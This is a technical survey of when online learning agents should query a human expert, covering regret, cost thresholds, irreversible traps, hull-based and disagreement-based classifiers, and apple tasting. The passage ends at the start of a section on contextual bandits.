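# When a deployed learning agent should ask an expert: queries, their cost and safety under constraints

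## What an agent gains and pays when it asks an expert

Several branches of machine learning, including active learning, selective sampling and safe reinforcement learning, study programs that can ask for help while they are still learning a job. At each decision, such a program (the agent) either acts on its own estimate of the right action or sends a query to an expert, usually a person, whose time costs something. All these branches address the question of when an answer is worth that cost.

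A triage system at a clinic, for example, handles patients one at a time. It reads each patient's symptoms and history, then either picks a treatment or calls a doctor. At the start, it has almost no information about which treatment suits which patient. Calling takes up the doctor's time, but a wrong treatment does harm that the clinic may not discover for months, if ever.

This triage system learns while deployed, unlike systems in the better-known research on learning to defer. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2025) explains that a learner in that research starts with a dataset of past cases, with correct labels and the expert's predictions, and is evaluated by its loss on later test cases. The triage system starts without this data and has to collect it by asking the expert, and the mistakes it makes along the way count against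 it.

### Rounds, states and regret

The horizon, *T*, is the number of patients in the run. The query count is the number of times the system calls the doctor over those *T* rounds. Whenever it treats a patient without calling, it relies on its own unverified judgement.

The simplest model of the clinic is a contextual bandit. In each round the agent sees a context (the patient's record), picks one action (a drug) from a finite set, and learns the reward of that action only. In this model, today's treatment has no effect on the next case.

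That omission matters if the system treats the same patient over several weeks. The usual model is then a Markov decision process (MDP). Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) give a standard version in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a number of steps *H* after which the episode ends and a new one begins. A policy maps states to actions, and its value is the total reward it earns on average.

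Regret measures how much worse the agent does than some reference. For a contextual bandit, Su, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *MixUCB*, write it as

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[f^*(x_t,a^*_t)-f^*(x_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $f^*(x,a)$ is the true expected reward of action *a* in context *x*, $a_t$ is the agent's action and $a^*_t$ the best one. Other authors choose other references. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, compare the agent with its own expert, whom they call a mentor and who need not be optimal.

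Papers also differ on whether regret includes the doctor's fee, so their bounds measure different things. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) adds the cost of every query to the regret. So do Réveillard and colleagues, who compare the learner with an oracle that gets the expert's answers for free. Plaut and colleagues count regret and queries separately, as does *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023). A system that calls a perfect doctor for every patient has zero regret if queries are counted separately, but if their cost is included, its regret is *c* times *T*, where *c* is the price of a call, which is about as bad as a learner can do.

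A quantity is sublinear if it grows more slowly than *T*, so that its average per round falls to zero. If the query count is roughly $\sqrt{T}$, the system makes 100 calls for the first 10,000 patients, or 1%, and 1,000 calls for the first million, or 0.1%. A system that calls the expert for about one patient in a thousand forever has a linear query count, even though that rate is low. Plaut and colleagues require both regret and the query count to be sublinear, because an agent could easily limit regret by always asking or avoid queries by never asking.

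### What the doctor can tell the system

A query can bring back quite different things.

| Kind of answer | In the clinic | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The doctor names the condition | Nothing about this case, if the doctor is reliable |
| Verdict on the agent's guess | "Wrong" | Which label was right |
| Action | The doctor prescribes a drug | How well it worked, and how others would have done |
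| Action and outcome | The doctor prescribes, and the result comes back | How the other drugs would have done |
| Reward estimates | The doctor predicts how well each drug would work | The error in the predictions |
| Comparison | The doctor prefers drug A to drug B | By how much, and where drug C stands |
| Safety ruling | "Unsafe for this patient" | How close the case was to the limit, and what would be best |

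Su and colleagues study three settings of one problem, in which the learner receives the action alone, the action with its outcome, or the full set of reward estimates. They justify the first with a medical example, where a doctor takes over the choice of treatment and the learner may never see how the patient fared. The full set of estimates gives the learner the most information but requires the most work from the expert. Comparisons require less work. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023), Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues use an expert who only has to say, with some noise, which of two actions is better. People can also teach by, for instance, demonstrating a whole episode or commenting on one feature of the behaviour, and *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) catalogues these other kinds of feedback.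 Designs for deciding when to ask mostly use the short answers in the table.

Experts also make mistakes. Réveillard and colleagues assume an expert who always gives the correct label. Su and colleagues let the expert pick action *a* with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha f^*(x,a))$, where α measures competence. At α = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as α grows the expert settles on the best action. For two drugs with expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, a doctor with α = 5 picks the better one about 88% of the time. In this model, the doctor errs most often when the drugs' expected rewards are nearly equal, so the errors tend to lose little reward.

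The timing of an expert's answer matters as much as its content. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor shows the agent the right action before it has to act. In Bennett and colleagues' model, the agent may ask only between episodes, and only about states it has already visited, so the answer always comes too late for the decision that prompted the question. Such an agent needs a fallback policy, a way of acting that its designers know to be safe before learning starts. For a cleaning robot, this could be standing still.

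In Su and colleagues' model, an agent that does not ask in a given round still sees the reward of its own action. In the models of Réveillard and colleagues, and in selective sampling generally, it gets no feedback in that round.

### The price of a single decision

Suppose a call costs *c*, an unverified error costs *w*, a correct action costs nothing, and the doctor is always right. Let *p* be the probability that the system's own choice is right. Acting then costs $(1-p)w$ on average and asking costs *c*, so acting is cheaper when

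$$(1-p)\,w < c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1-\frac{c}{w}.$$

With *c* = 10 and *w* = 200, the threshold is 0.95. A system that is right with probability 0.90 loses 20 on average by acting, which is more than *c*, so it should call the expert. At 0.97 it loses 6, which is less than *c*, so it should act.

C. K. Chow introduced the rule in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates it for a yes-or-no problem in which an error costs 1 and declining costs *c*: answer yes if the probability of yes is above $1-c$, answer no if it is below *c*, and decline in between. The classifier only needs to know which side of each threshold the probability is on, so it need not tell 0.96 from 0.99 when both are above $1-c$. A coin toss between two options costs *w*/2 on average, here 100, so the agent should never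 call a doctor who charges more than that.

The threshold drops if a correct unaided guess earns a reward. Réveillard and colleagues give a reward α ≤ 0 for calling the expert (their α is unrelated to competence), β ≥ 0 for a right guess and γ ≤ α for a wrong one. By the same comparison of averages, the agent should guess when $p > (\alpha-\gamma)/(\beta-\gamma)$. With α = −10, β = 0 and γ = −200, the threshold is again 0.95. Raising β to 20 lowers it to about 0.86.

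All of this assumes that the system's estimate of *p* is calibrated, meaning that choices it rates at 90% are right 90% of the time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that under this assumption $1-c/w$ is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. They study language-model agents that escalate, or pass a decision to a person, and the thresholds they measured varied widely between models. They also prove that a constant bias in the estimate raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. If the triage system overestimates *p* by 0.03, it starts acting at a true probability of 0.92, where acting loses 16 on average and a call costs 10.

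A new learner is likely to have this problem. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data, and in its first weeks at the clinic the learner has very little data to estimate them from.

The other input, *c*, is no easier to determine. The feeding robot in *To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024) uses a learned model of the person's workload to decide whether to ask for help. Krueger and colleagues point out that keeping someone on call is costly even if the agent never asks.

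### Answers that serve more than one patient

The threshold of 0.95 counts only the one correct treatment that the doctor's answer provides, which undervalues the answer for an agent that can learn from it. When an agent in Réveillard and colleagues' model guesses, it sees neither the right label nor its own reward, so its data don't change. If the triage system misreads a common rash, it will misread the next cases of that rash too.

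Some home-made arithmetic (an extension of the one-shot rule, not a theorem from any of the papers cited here) gives the size of the effect. Say ten patients will arrive with identical cases. If the system guesses, it is right ten times or wrong ten times, so guessing costs $(1-p)\times 10\times 200 = 2000(1-p)$ on average. One call costs 10 and settles all ten. Guessing is therefore worthwhile only if

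$$p > 1-\frac{10}{2000} = 0.995,$$

and for *n* identical cases the threshold is $1-c/(nw)$. At *p* = 0.97 the one-shot rule recommends acting. Over the ten patients that advice costs 60 on average, against 10 for the call.

Most of the increase comes from the missing feedback. If each error came to light immediately, the system could treat the first patient on its own judgement and call the doctor only after a failure. The expected cost of that plan is $(1-p)(200+10)$, which is lower than the cost of an immediate call when *p* exceeds about 0.952. So a clinic that follows up its patients needs far fewer calls than one that does not, at least for errors it can tolerate once.

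Real patients are never identical, so the hard part is knowing how far an expert's answer about one patient applies to the next. Each design needs some assumption about this.

Krueger and colleagues study the value of an answer over a whole run. Their agent chooses repeatedly among *K* actions and sees the reward only if it pays a query cost. They argue that the best strategy is to query for some number of rounds and then stop for good. After a round without a query, the agent has the same information as before and fewer rounds left in which to use an answer, so if a query was not worth its cost in that round, it cannot be worth it later. The threshold in the clinic example falls in the same way, from 0.995 with ten identical cases to go, to about 0.983 with three, and back to 0.95 for the last patient.

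Krueger and colleagues note that an agent stops asking too early if it stops whenever one more answer is unlikely to change its current choice. One more data point usually changes nothing, so its estimated value is near zero even when five more together might well overturn the choice. Their heuristic instead estimates the number of queries $\hat m$ needed to change the agent's choice, and the agent keeps asking as long as $c\,\hat m$ is less than a constant times the regret it expects from committing now. In simulations over 10,000 rounds, this heuristic never quite beat the alternatives at any single query cost, but it held up better than they did across different costs.

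Worst-case regret grows faster when an agent incurs a penalty for each reward it observes. It grows like $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, compared with $T^{1/2}$ in an ordinary bandit problem, where the agent sees its reward without penalty. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 rather than 1,000, ignoring constants. Krueger and colleagues attribute the gap to actions that are almost equally good. An ordinary learner loses very little while it tells them apart, because either choice is nearly right, but a learner penalized for observing incurs the full penalty each time.

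Some information is not worth asking for, though. The opening position in chess occurs once in every game whatever the player does, so learning its reward cannot improve any decision. Krueger and colleagues conclude that an agent should never query such unavoidable states.

### Errors that trial cannot teach

So far we have assumed that every error causes a fixed loss. But an agent cannot recover from some errors, so it cannot learn to avoid them by trial and error, even in principle.

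Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives the argument with two tiny environments. In the first, the agent starts in a state where action *a* earns a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there. Action *b* moves it to a trap, a state that permanently lowers the reward it can earn. In this trap, the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does. The second environment is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped.

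Before its first move, an agent cannot know which of the two environments it is in. Suppose it chooses *a* with probability *q*. It then falls into the trap with probability $1-q$ in one environment and *q* in the other, and at least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more. So in at least one environment its expected regret is about *T*/2 or more, which is linear in *T*. A more sophisticated algorithm does not help, because the agent can only identify the environment by trying an action that may trap it. Avoiding untried actions does not help either, because both actions are untried at the first move.

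Plaut and colleagues call their version the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. It has no good choice about an untried action, since avoiding it may mean missing Heaven and trying it may lead to Hell.

The literature handles this problem in three ways. The most common is to assume that there are no traps, so that the agent can recover from any error. Many classical guarantees depend on this assumption. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, quotes a well-known regret bound of order $dS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for an MDP with *S* states and *A* actions. Here *d* is the diameter, the number of steps a policy needs on average to get from one state to any other. If the MDP has a trap, an agent that enters it can never reach some states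 again, so the diameter is infinite and the bound no longer limits regret. Leike's own proof of sublinear regret covers a much wider class of environments, but it also assumes that the agent can recover from mistakes.

A second way is to allow resets, which return the agent to the start after each episode, whatever it has done. This is reasonable for a video game or a simulator, but not for a surgical robot. Some papers get the same effect by scoring the agent only on how well it does from wherever it has ended up. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent already in Hell then counts as a success, because every action there is equally good. Kosoy adds that, in sufficiently general environments, algorithms built to do well by such measures eventually enter every trap they encounter.

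The remaining way is to give the agent prior knowledge or someone to ask. Kosoy argues for asking because the knowledge needed for any task a person can do already exists, but much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally. In the two-environment example, a single query is enough, because a doctor who can tell *a* from *b* picks the harmless one and the agent sees which it was. Kosoy's algorithm extends this idea to larger problems by handing an action to an advisor unless it can establish that the action is safe. It replaces the assumption that the agent can recover from any mistake with the assumption that the advisor never walks into a trap. The second assumption seems much easier to accept for a clinic with competent doctors.

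The threshold rule supports the same conclusion. An agent that falls into a trap loses all the reward still to come, so *w* grows with the number of rounds left. If each of the next 10,000 rounds is worth 1 and calling the expert reduces the reward by 10, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 99.9% sure that the action is harmless. In Kosoy's example, if the two environments are equally likely, the agent starts out 50% sure that the action is harmless.

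### Two meanings of "safe"

"Safe" has two meanings in this work. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) includes both when it defines safe reinforcement learning as maximising expected return where it is important to ensure reasonable performance, respect safety constraints, or both.

In the first sense of "safe", an agent is safe if its total reward stays close to that of the reference. Traps are bad because they destroy reward, so an agent with sublinear regret must have largely avoided them. Kosoy uses the word this way, calling an action safe if it does not destroy long-term value. Under this definition, a harm adds to regret only if the reward function penalizes it.

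On the second meaning, some actions break a rule, and no amount of reward makes up for it. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) write the general problem as maximising a policy's value subject to a safety constraint, and describe seven common forms of the constraint. One of the most popular forms limits the expected total of some safety cost, so it can tolerate an occasional serious violation if the average stays low. The strictest forms require the agent to stay within the limit at every step with probability 1. Bennett and colleagues adopt a rule of this strictest kind. Each action in each state is either safe or unsafe, and the agent may never take an unsafe one, even in training. They treat near-optimal reward as a separate goal and measure it against the best policy that obeys the rule.

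An agent can satisfy its constraints or achieve low regret without doing both. A triage system that refers every patient to the doctor breaks no rule but is useless. Another might have low regret, with excellent average outcomes over the year, even though it broke a constraint by prescribing a forbidden combination of drugs once in its first week.

A strict constraint also changes the decision to ask, because it is equivalent to letting *w* go to infinity in the threshold rule. Then $1-c/w$ goes to 1, and the agent may act alone only when it is certain. A learner can reach certainty if its designers can list the candidate rules in advance and the true rule is among them. The version space is the set of candidates that agree with all the expert's answers so far. The region of disagreement is the set of inputs on which the rules in the version space still give different answers.

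Suppose home treatment is safe up to some cutoff in body temperature, and the doctor has ruled it safe at 37.8°C and unsafe at 39.4°C. The cutoff could be anywhere between those two readings. A patient at 37.5°C is below every possible cutoff, so the system can act without asking. A patient at 38.6°C is above some possible cutoffs and below others, so the system has to call the doctor or use its fallback. Either answer from the doctor would halve the range where the cutoff could be.

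## A classifier that pays for every expert label

Customer-support software often starts with no stored answers. A person handles the first questions, and the software tries to reuse that person's answers when later customers ask the same thing in different words. Réveillard and colleagues study a simplified version of this task. For each question, the agent either pays an expert for the correct label or guesses and learns nothing.

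The agent receives each question as an embedding, a list of *d* numbers that a language model computes from the text. Questions with similar meanings become nearby points in *d*-dimensional space. Each of the *N* labels stands for one stored answer. The questions are drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the agent does not know.

The rewards are again α for an expert call, β for a right guess and γ for a wrong one. The oracle with free expert answers earns β in every round, so the regret is

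$$R(T)=\beta T-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]=(\beta-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[C_T]+(\beta-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[M_T],$$

where $r_t$ is the agent's reward in round *t*, $C_T$ the query count and $M_T$ the number of wrong guesses. In the experiments α = −1, β = 1 and γ = −10, so each query adds 2 to the regret and each wrong guess adds 11.

### The hull rule

The Conservative Hull-based Classifier (CHC) keeps a separate set of expert-labelled questions for each label. The convex hull of such a set is the smallest convex shape that contains all its points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. When a question arrives, the agent does the following:

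1. It checks whether the question lies inside the hull of any label.
2. If so, it answers with that label.
3. If not, it queries the expert and adds the question to the set for the label it receives, which enlarges that hull.

This rule never gives a wrong answer if the expert's labels divide the space into convex regions, one for each label. A convex region contains every straight line between two of its points, so it also contains the hull of any points inside it. A question inside the "refunds" hull is therefore in the "refunds" region. The regions are convex if, for example, each label has one typical question and the expert always picks the label whose typical question is nearest.

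The agent only has to check whether the new point is a weighted average of the labelled ones, and a linear program can do that in polynomial time. The agent does not have to construct the hulls, which would be very slow in high dimensions.

The guarantee fails if a region is not convex. Suppose a doctor wants to see every patient whose temperature is below 35°C or above 39°C. After expert labels at 34.5°C and 40°C, the hull for "see the doctor" also covers all normal temperatures. The agent would never detect this error, because it gets no labels for questions inside a hull.

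### Counting queries in one dimension

With *d* = 1, each label's region is an interval, and its hull is the stretch between the lowest and highest labelled points. Say *n* questions arrive in one such interval. The first always triggers a query. The *k*th triggers one only if it is lower or higher than all the earlier ones. Each of the *k* questions is equally likely to be the lowest, and equally likely to be the highest, so this happens with probability 2/*k*. The expected number of queries is

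$$1+\sum_{k=2}^{n}\frac{2}{k}=2H_n-1,$$

where $H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$ is the harmonic number, which grows like the logarithm of *n*.

With two equally common labels and 10,000 questions, each interval receives about 5,000 questions. $H_{5000}$ is about 9.09, so each label requires about 17 queries, or about 34 in total. A million questions would require only about 53 queries in total.

The simulations by Réveillard and colleagues agree closely with this formula. With five labels and 5,000 uniformly distributed questions, CHC had an average regret of 142, or 71 queries at 2 each. The formula gives 70 queries for five labels of equal size.

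Their theorem for this case bounds the regret by $2(\beta-\alpha)N\log(T+1)$, or about 37 queries in the example with two labels. It holds for any distribution in which no single value has positive probability. They also prove that every algorithm has at least logarithmic regret in the worst case, so CHC is optimal in one dimension up to a constant factor. But that factor is large, because the lower bound for two labels and 10,000 questions is less than a tenth of one query. The optimality result therefore concerns how fast the regret grows and does not settle whether another algorithm could need 20 queries instead of 34.

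### CAL, the older rule behind it

The agent can improve on 34, at least if it knows a little more about the labels. With the clinic's temperature cutoff, for instance, a ruling that 37.8°C is safe means 36.5°C is safe too. CHC would still query at 36.5°C if it had no safe reading that low, because the point lies outside the hull.

In 1994, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed an algorithm, known as CAL, that avoids this unnecessary query. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes its principle as never requesting a label that the learner can deduce from what it already has. The agent starts with every candidate rule in its version space. If a new input falls in the region of disagreement, it queries the expert and discards every rule that the answer contradicts. Otherwise it uses the label that all the remaining rules share.

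When all the rules in the version space agree on a label, the agent loses nothing by not asking. The true rule is still among them, so the label they agree on is correct. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) points out that CAL therefore always has the same version space as a learner that sees every label.

For the temperature rule, the *k*th patient on the safe side triggers a query only if the reading is the highest so far on that side, which has probability 1/*k*. With 5,000 patients on each side, CAL needs about $2H_{5000}$, or 18 queries. This is roughly half as many as CHC needs, because only one end of each interval triggers queries. Réveillard and colleagues describe a refinement of CHC that makes deductions of this kind, but they leave it out of their analysis and experiments.

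They call CHC a computationally efficient approximation of CAL for convex regions. Among classifiers that never err, CAL makes the fewest label requests, as long as the true rule is among the candidates. But it is usually too slow to run, because the agent must check for every input whether any two surviving rules disagree. Bennett and colleagues use the same region of disagreement for rulings on whether an action is safe.

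How much CAL saves depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks. The usual measure is the disagreement coefficient,

$$\theta=\sup_{r>0}\frac{\Pr(x\in \mathrm{DIS}(B_r))}{r},$$

where $B_r$ is the set of rules that differ from the true one on at most a fraction *r* of inputs, and $\mathrm{DIS}(B_r)$ is the set of inputs on which those rules disagree. For a cutoff, the rules in $B_r$ can disagree only on a fraction *r* of patients on either side of the true cutoff, so θ is at most 2. If θ is finite, *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) explains, CAL needs exponentially fewer labels than a passive learner to reach a given error rate. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% takes a passive learner about 100 times as many labels, but CAL only about twice as many.

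CAL depends on reliable labels. If the doctor misjudges even one patient, it permanently discards the true rule. The A² algorithm of Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford removes this weakness. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) describes how A² compares error rates over many labels and keeps every rule that could still be close to the best one. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) extended the approach to neural networks with NeuralCAL, which also queries only in the region of disagreement.

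### What more dimensions cost

In two or more dimensions, the hull of a label fills the middle of its region quickly but the corners slowly. Bárány and Buchta proved in 1993 that after *n* uniformly random points in a convex polytope (a shape with flat sides), the hull still misses a fraction of the volume that shrinks like $(\log n)^{d-1}/n$. This fraction is the probability that the next question in the region triggers a query. Adding it up over the run gives

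$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{(\log t)^{d-1}}{t}\approx\frac{(\log T)^d}{d},$$

so the regret is $O(\log^d T)$. Réveillard and colleagues extend the result from uniform points to any distribution whose density has a positive lower bound and a finite upper bound. They also cover points on the surface of a sphere, where text-embedding models usually place their outputs, and there the exponent is *d* − 1.

For any fixed *d*, this growth is sublinear and very slow, but the exponent matters a great deal for runs of realistic length. For two rectangular regions in the plane and 10,000 uniform questions, the main term of the bound is about 226 queries, compared with 34 on the line. In five dimensions, $(\log T)^d$ is about 66,000, more than the number of questions. The constant in front of it shrinks as *d* grows, but the bound is not very informative until *T* is exponential in *d*. Until then, the hulls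 cover almost none of the space, and CHC asks the expert about nearly every question.

A common embedding model such as E5 outputs 1,024 numbers for each text. No help desk will receive $e^{1024}$ questions, so a support system that used CHC on these embeddings would ask its expert about nearly every question.

### Classifiers for shorter runs

For runs with $T\le e^d$, Réveillard and colleagues propose the Center-based Classifier (CC). It asks the expert about every question until it has enough examples of each label to estimate that label's centre, the average of the questions with that label. It needs more examples if any two centres are close together. Once it has enough examples, it never asks again and gives each question the label with the nearest centre.

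CC's regret bound does not grow with *T* in these runs. For *N* equally common labels, it is proportional to $N\log N$, mainly because the time until every label has appeared grows at the same rate. With ten labels and the rewards above, the bound is about 780, whether the agent answers ten thousand questions or a million.

This result requires the questions for each label to form a tight cluster, with the cluster centres roughly nine times as far apart as a question typically lies from its own centre. The authors concede that this condition may be unrealistic on a sphere, where distances between centres cannot grow with the dimension. CC also stops collecting labels, so it would not detect if customers began to ask about something new.

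The more practical proposal is the Generalized Hull-based Classifier (GHC), with a tunable threshold τ between 0 and 1. Once the agent has at least one example of every label, it measures the distance from each new question to every hull. It guesses the nearest hull's label if the distance to that hull is at most τ times the distance to any other, and otherwise queries the expert. At τ = 0.5, every other hull must be at least twice as far away as the nearest one. At τ = 0, GHC is the same as CHC, and at τ = 1 the agent almost never asks.

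The next table gives the average regret over 5,000 simulated questions with five labels. In the clustered data, questions are mostly close to the typical question for their label. An agent that always asks the expert has a regret of 10,000.

| Dimension | CHC, uniform data | GHC at its best τ, uniform data | CHC, clustered data | GHC at its best τ, clustered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 110 | 130 | 106 |
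| 4 | 2,972 | 1,593 | 2,337 | 573 |
| 10 | 9,489 | 5,233 | 8,821 | 23 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 9,559 | 10,000 | 23 |

On clustered data in 50 dimensions, GHC needs little more than one example of each label, while CHC asks the expert about every question. CHC gets no benefit from clusters because it never answers a question outside a hull, even when the question is close to one. On uniform data in 50 dimensions, no setting of GHC does much better than always asking.

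GHC has no regret bound. Its guesses add nothing to the hulls, so the hulls no longer come from a random sample of questions, and the theorems about random points do not apply.

### Results on real questions

Real questions seem to be closer to the clustered case. Réveillard and colleagues built a dataset of 7,365 questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, divided into 1,103 groups that each share one answer. They gave the agent one example from each group for free and ran it on the remaining 6,262 questions.

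Always asking would have produced a regret of 12,524. With embeddings from Mistral E5, a 7-billion-parameter model, GHC had a regret of 836 at τ = 0.90. Each query adds 2 to the regret and each wrong guess adds 11, so GHC made at most 418 queries (7% of the questions) and at most 76 wrong guesses (1%). With τ = 1 it never asked, and its 368 wrong guesses produced a regret of 4,048. A clustering method that also never asked had a regret of 2,442. CC's lowest regret was 3,289.

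These encouraging numbers depend on a τ chosen after the fact. At τ = 0.70 the regret was 2,705, more than three times as high as with the best τ. The best τ was 0.8 on ComQA, a set of factual questions from the WikiAnswers forum, and only 0.3 on CQADupStack, which comes from technical forums and has just 1.34 questions per group on average. A deployed agent could not find these values from its own performance, because it never learns which of its guesses were wrong. It would need a labelled sample from the same source, which would add to the labelling cost.

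Treating these examples as free also understates the cost, because a new help desk does not have a list of the 1,103 things its customers will ask about.

The agent improved with experience even on CQADupStack, the hardest dataset. Its average regret per question fell from about one half after 3,000 questions to about one third after 24,000.

### When an adversary picks the inputs

So far the questions have come at random from a fixed distribution. This assumption keeps the query count low, because random questions rarely fall in the narrow gap where the agent is still unsure, but an adversary can make every question fall there.

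Réveillard and colleagues show this for two labels on the interval from 0 to 1, with a boundary that the adversary knows and the agent does not. The questions follow a binary search. The first is at 0.5, and each later one is at the midpoint of the interval that still contains the boundary, so the second is at 0.25 if the boundary is to the left of 0.5 and at 0.75 if it is to the right. If all boundaries were equally likely at the start, the boundary is equally likely to be on either side of each new question, even when the agent has paid for every earlier label. The agent must therefore either pay again or make a guess that is no better than a coin toss.

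With the rewards above, a query adds 2 to the regret and a coin toss adds 5.5 on average. The regret is therefore linear in *T* whatever the agent does. This holds even if the adversary must write down every question before seeing any of the agent's choices.

The attack requires infinitely many possible boundaries. If a temperature cutoff must be a multiple of 0.1°C between 36 and 42, there are 61 candidates, and the binary search ends after at most six queries. More generally, every CAL query removes at least one rule from the version space, so with *N* candidate rules CAL makes at most *N* − 1 queries, even against an adversary. This bound still requires one of the candidates to be exactly right.

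### Trading mistakes for queries

Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) drop that requirement in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*. One of their examples is a smart speaker whose small built-in model can send difficult requests to a large model in the cloud. The small model may never be good enough for some requests, so it can be right to never stop asking for help with them. As in the help-desk model, the agent sees the correct label only when it asks.

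In this setting, each candidate rule either gives a label or abstains, which means asking the expert. The agent is compared with the rule that abstains least among those that make no mistakes over the whole run. It aims to make few mistakes and few excess queries, meaning queries beyond the number that rule would make.

Their algorithm also keeps a version space, from which it removes any rule it has seen make a mistake. If all the remaining rules agree on an input, the agent follows them. If they disagree, it asks with a small probability *p* and otherwise picks one of the labels they give. There are at most about *pT* of these random queries, and they expose a bad rule after it has made about 1/*p* mistakes on average. With $p=T^{-m}$, the agent makes on the order of $T^m$ mistakes and $T^{1-m}$ excess queries, even if an adversary picks the inputs.

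For *T* = 1,000,000 and *m* = 1/2, this gives 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 excess queries. With *m* = 1/4, there are about 32 mistakes and 32,000 excess queries. Setting *m* to 1/4 would probably suit a clinic better, and 1/2 a smart speaker.

These figures leave out substantial factors that depend on the number of rules *N*. The proven bound on mistakes is $9N\log(2N/\delta)/p$, where δ is the probability that the bound fails. With ten rules, δ = 0.01 and *p* = 0.001, it allows 684,000 mistakes in a million rounds. The result is useful for understanding growth rates, but not for forecasting how a particular system will perform.

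Gangrade and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the exponents. Suppose the same type of request keeps coming back, and the agent must choose between a rule that always answers it and one that always abstains. In one world the answer is always right, so every query is an excess query. In another, each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. An agent that makes 1,000 queries in the second world has a 37% chance of seeing no errors. If it sees none, it has no reason to stop answering, and it makes about 1,000 mistakes over a million requests. In general, *K* queries can easily miss an error rate of 1/*K*, which leads to about *T*/*K* mistakes over *T* requests. The number of mistakes times the number of excess queries is therefore at least of order *T*.

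CHC seems to break this limit, since it makes no mistakes and needs only a logarithmic number of queries in one dimension. This is possible because the expert in its model always gives the same label to the same question, so the agent never needs to ask the same question twice. When the right answer varies between cases that look identical to the agent, even many correct answers do not guarantee that the next one will be correct.

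An agent can make few excess queries and still make many queries in total. If the best error-free rule abstains on 5% of inputs, an agent that matches it makes 50,000 queries in a million rounds, and the count grows linearly with the number of rounds *T*.

In tests on image recognition and gas-sensor data, all 600 candidate rules made mistakes, so the authors relaxed the algorithm to tolerate a small error rate. It still came close to the best trade-off available in hindsight. They call the random queries somewhat unsatisfying and expect an agent that chose when to ask based on the input to do better.

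### Apple tasting

In all the models above, the learner can get a label only by asking, and every query has a cost. Apple tasting is a related problem in which one of the two predictions reveals the true label. The learner tastes or discards apples one at a time. It makes a mistake if it tastes a rotten apple or discards a good one, but it learns which kind an apple was only by tasting it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, credit the model to Helmbold and colleagues (2000) and give spam filtering as an example. Users see the emails that the filter lets through and can report errors, but they rarely check the spam folder.

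In this model, a learner can gain information without a penalty, because tasting a good apple is the right decision anyway. Suppose there are infinitely many varieties and exactly one is rotten. A learner that tastes every new variety makes at most one mistake. CAL does badly on the same problem because any untried variety could be the rotten one. All untried varieties are therefore in the region of disagreement, and the agent has to request a label and incur a penalty each time a new variety appears.

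Apple tasting becomes much harder if exactly one variety is good, because nearly every taste is then a mistake and discarding an apple gives the learner no information. The expected number of mistakes in the worst case grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Raman and colleagues prove that when one of the candidate rules is exactly right, this number can only stay constant, grow like $\sqrt{T}$, or grow linearly. With feedback after every prediction, only the constant and linear rates are possible.

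Both examples assume that an adversary decides which apple comes next. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose the order instead, like a company that decides which applicants to interview first and learns only about those it interviews. They find four possible rates when one of the rules is exactly right. At the new rate, which lies between constant and $\sqrt{T}$, the number of mistakes keeps growing, but no faster than the logarithm of the number of apples.

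## Contextual bandits that learn only from expert answers

Two good doctors may prescribe different drugs for the same patient. The hull rule and CAL cannot handle such disagreement because they treat every label as conclusive. In Sekhari and colleagues' version of selective sampling, the agent instead estimates how likely the expert is to choose each action, and keeps asking as long as the estimate leaves the best action in doubt.

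In each round, the agent sees a context, picks one of *K* actions and then decides whether to query the expert. A query returns one noisy answer, drawn from a probability distribution that is fixed for each context and unknown to the agent. The answer comes after the agent has acted, so it can only improve later decisions. Without a query, the agent gets no feedback, as in the help-desk model. The contexts may come in any order, including one that an adversary picks.

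Regret measures how much less often the agent matches the expert's answers than it would by always choosing the expert's most likely action, so if most doctors share a bad habit, an agent that copies it has no regret.

### The rule for asking

Suppose the clinic has two drugs, A and B, and the doctor picks B with probability $(1+f^*(x))/2$. If $f^*(x)=0.4$, the doctor picks B 70% of the time. If it is −0.4, the doctor picks A 70% of the time, and if it is 0, the doctor picks each drug half the time.

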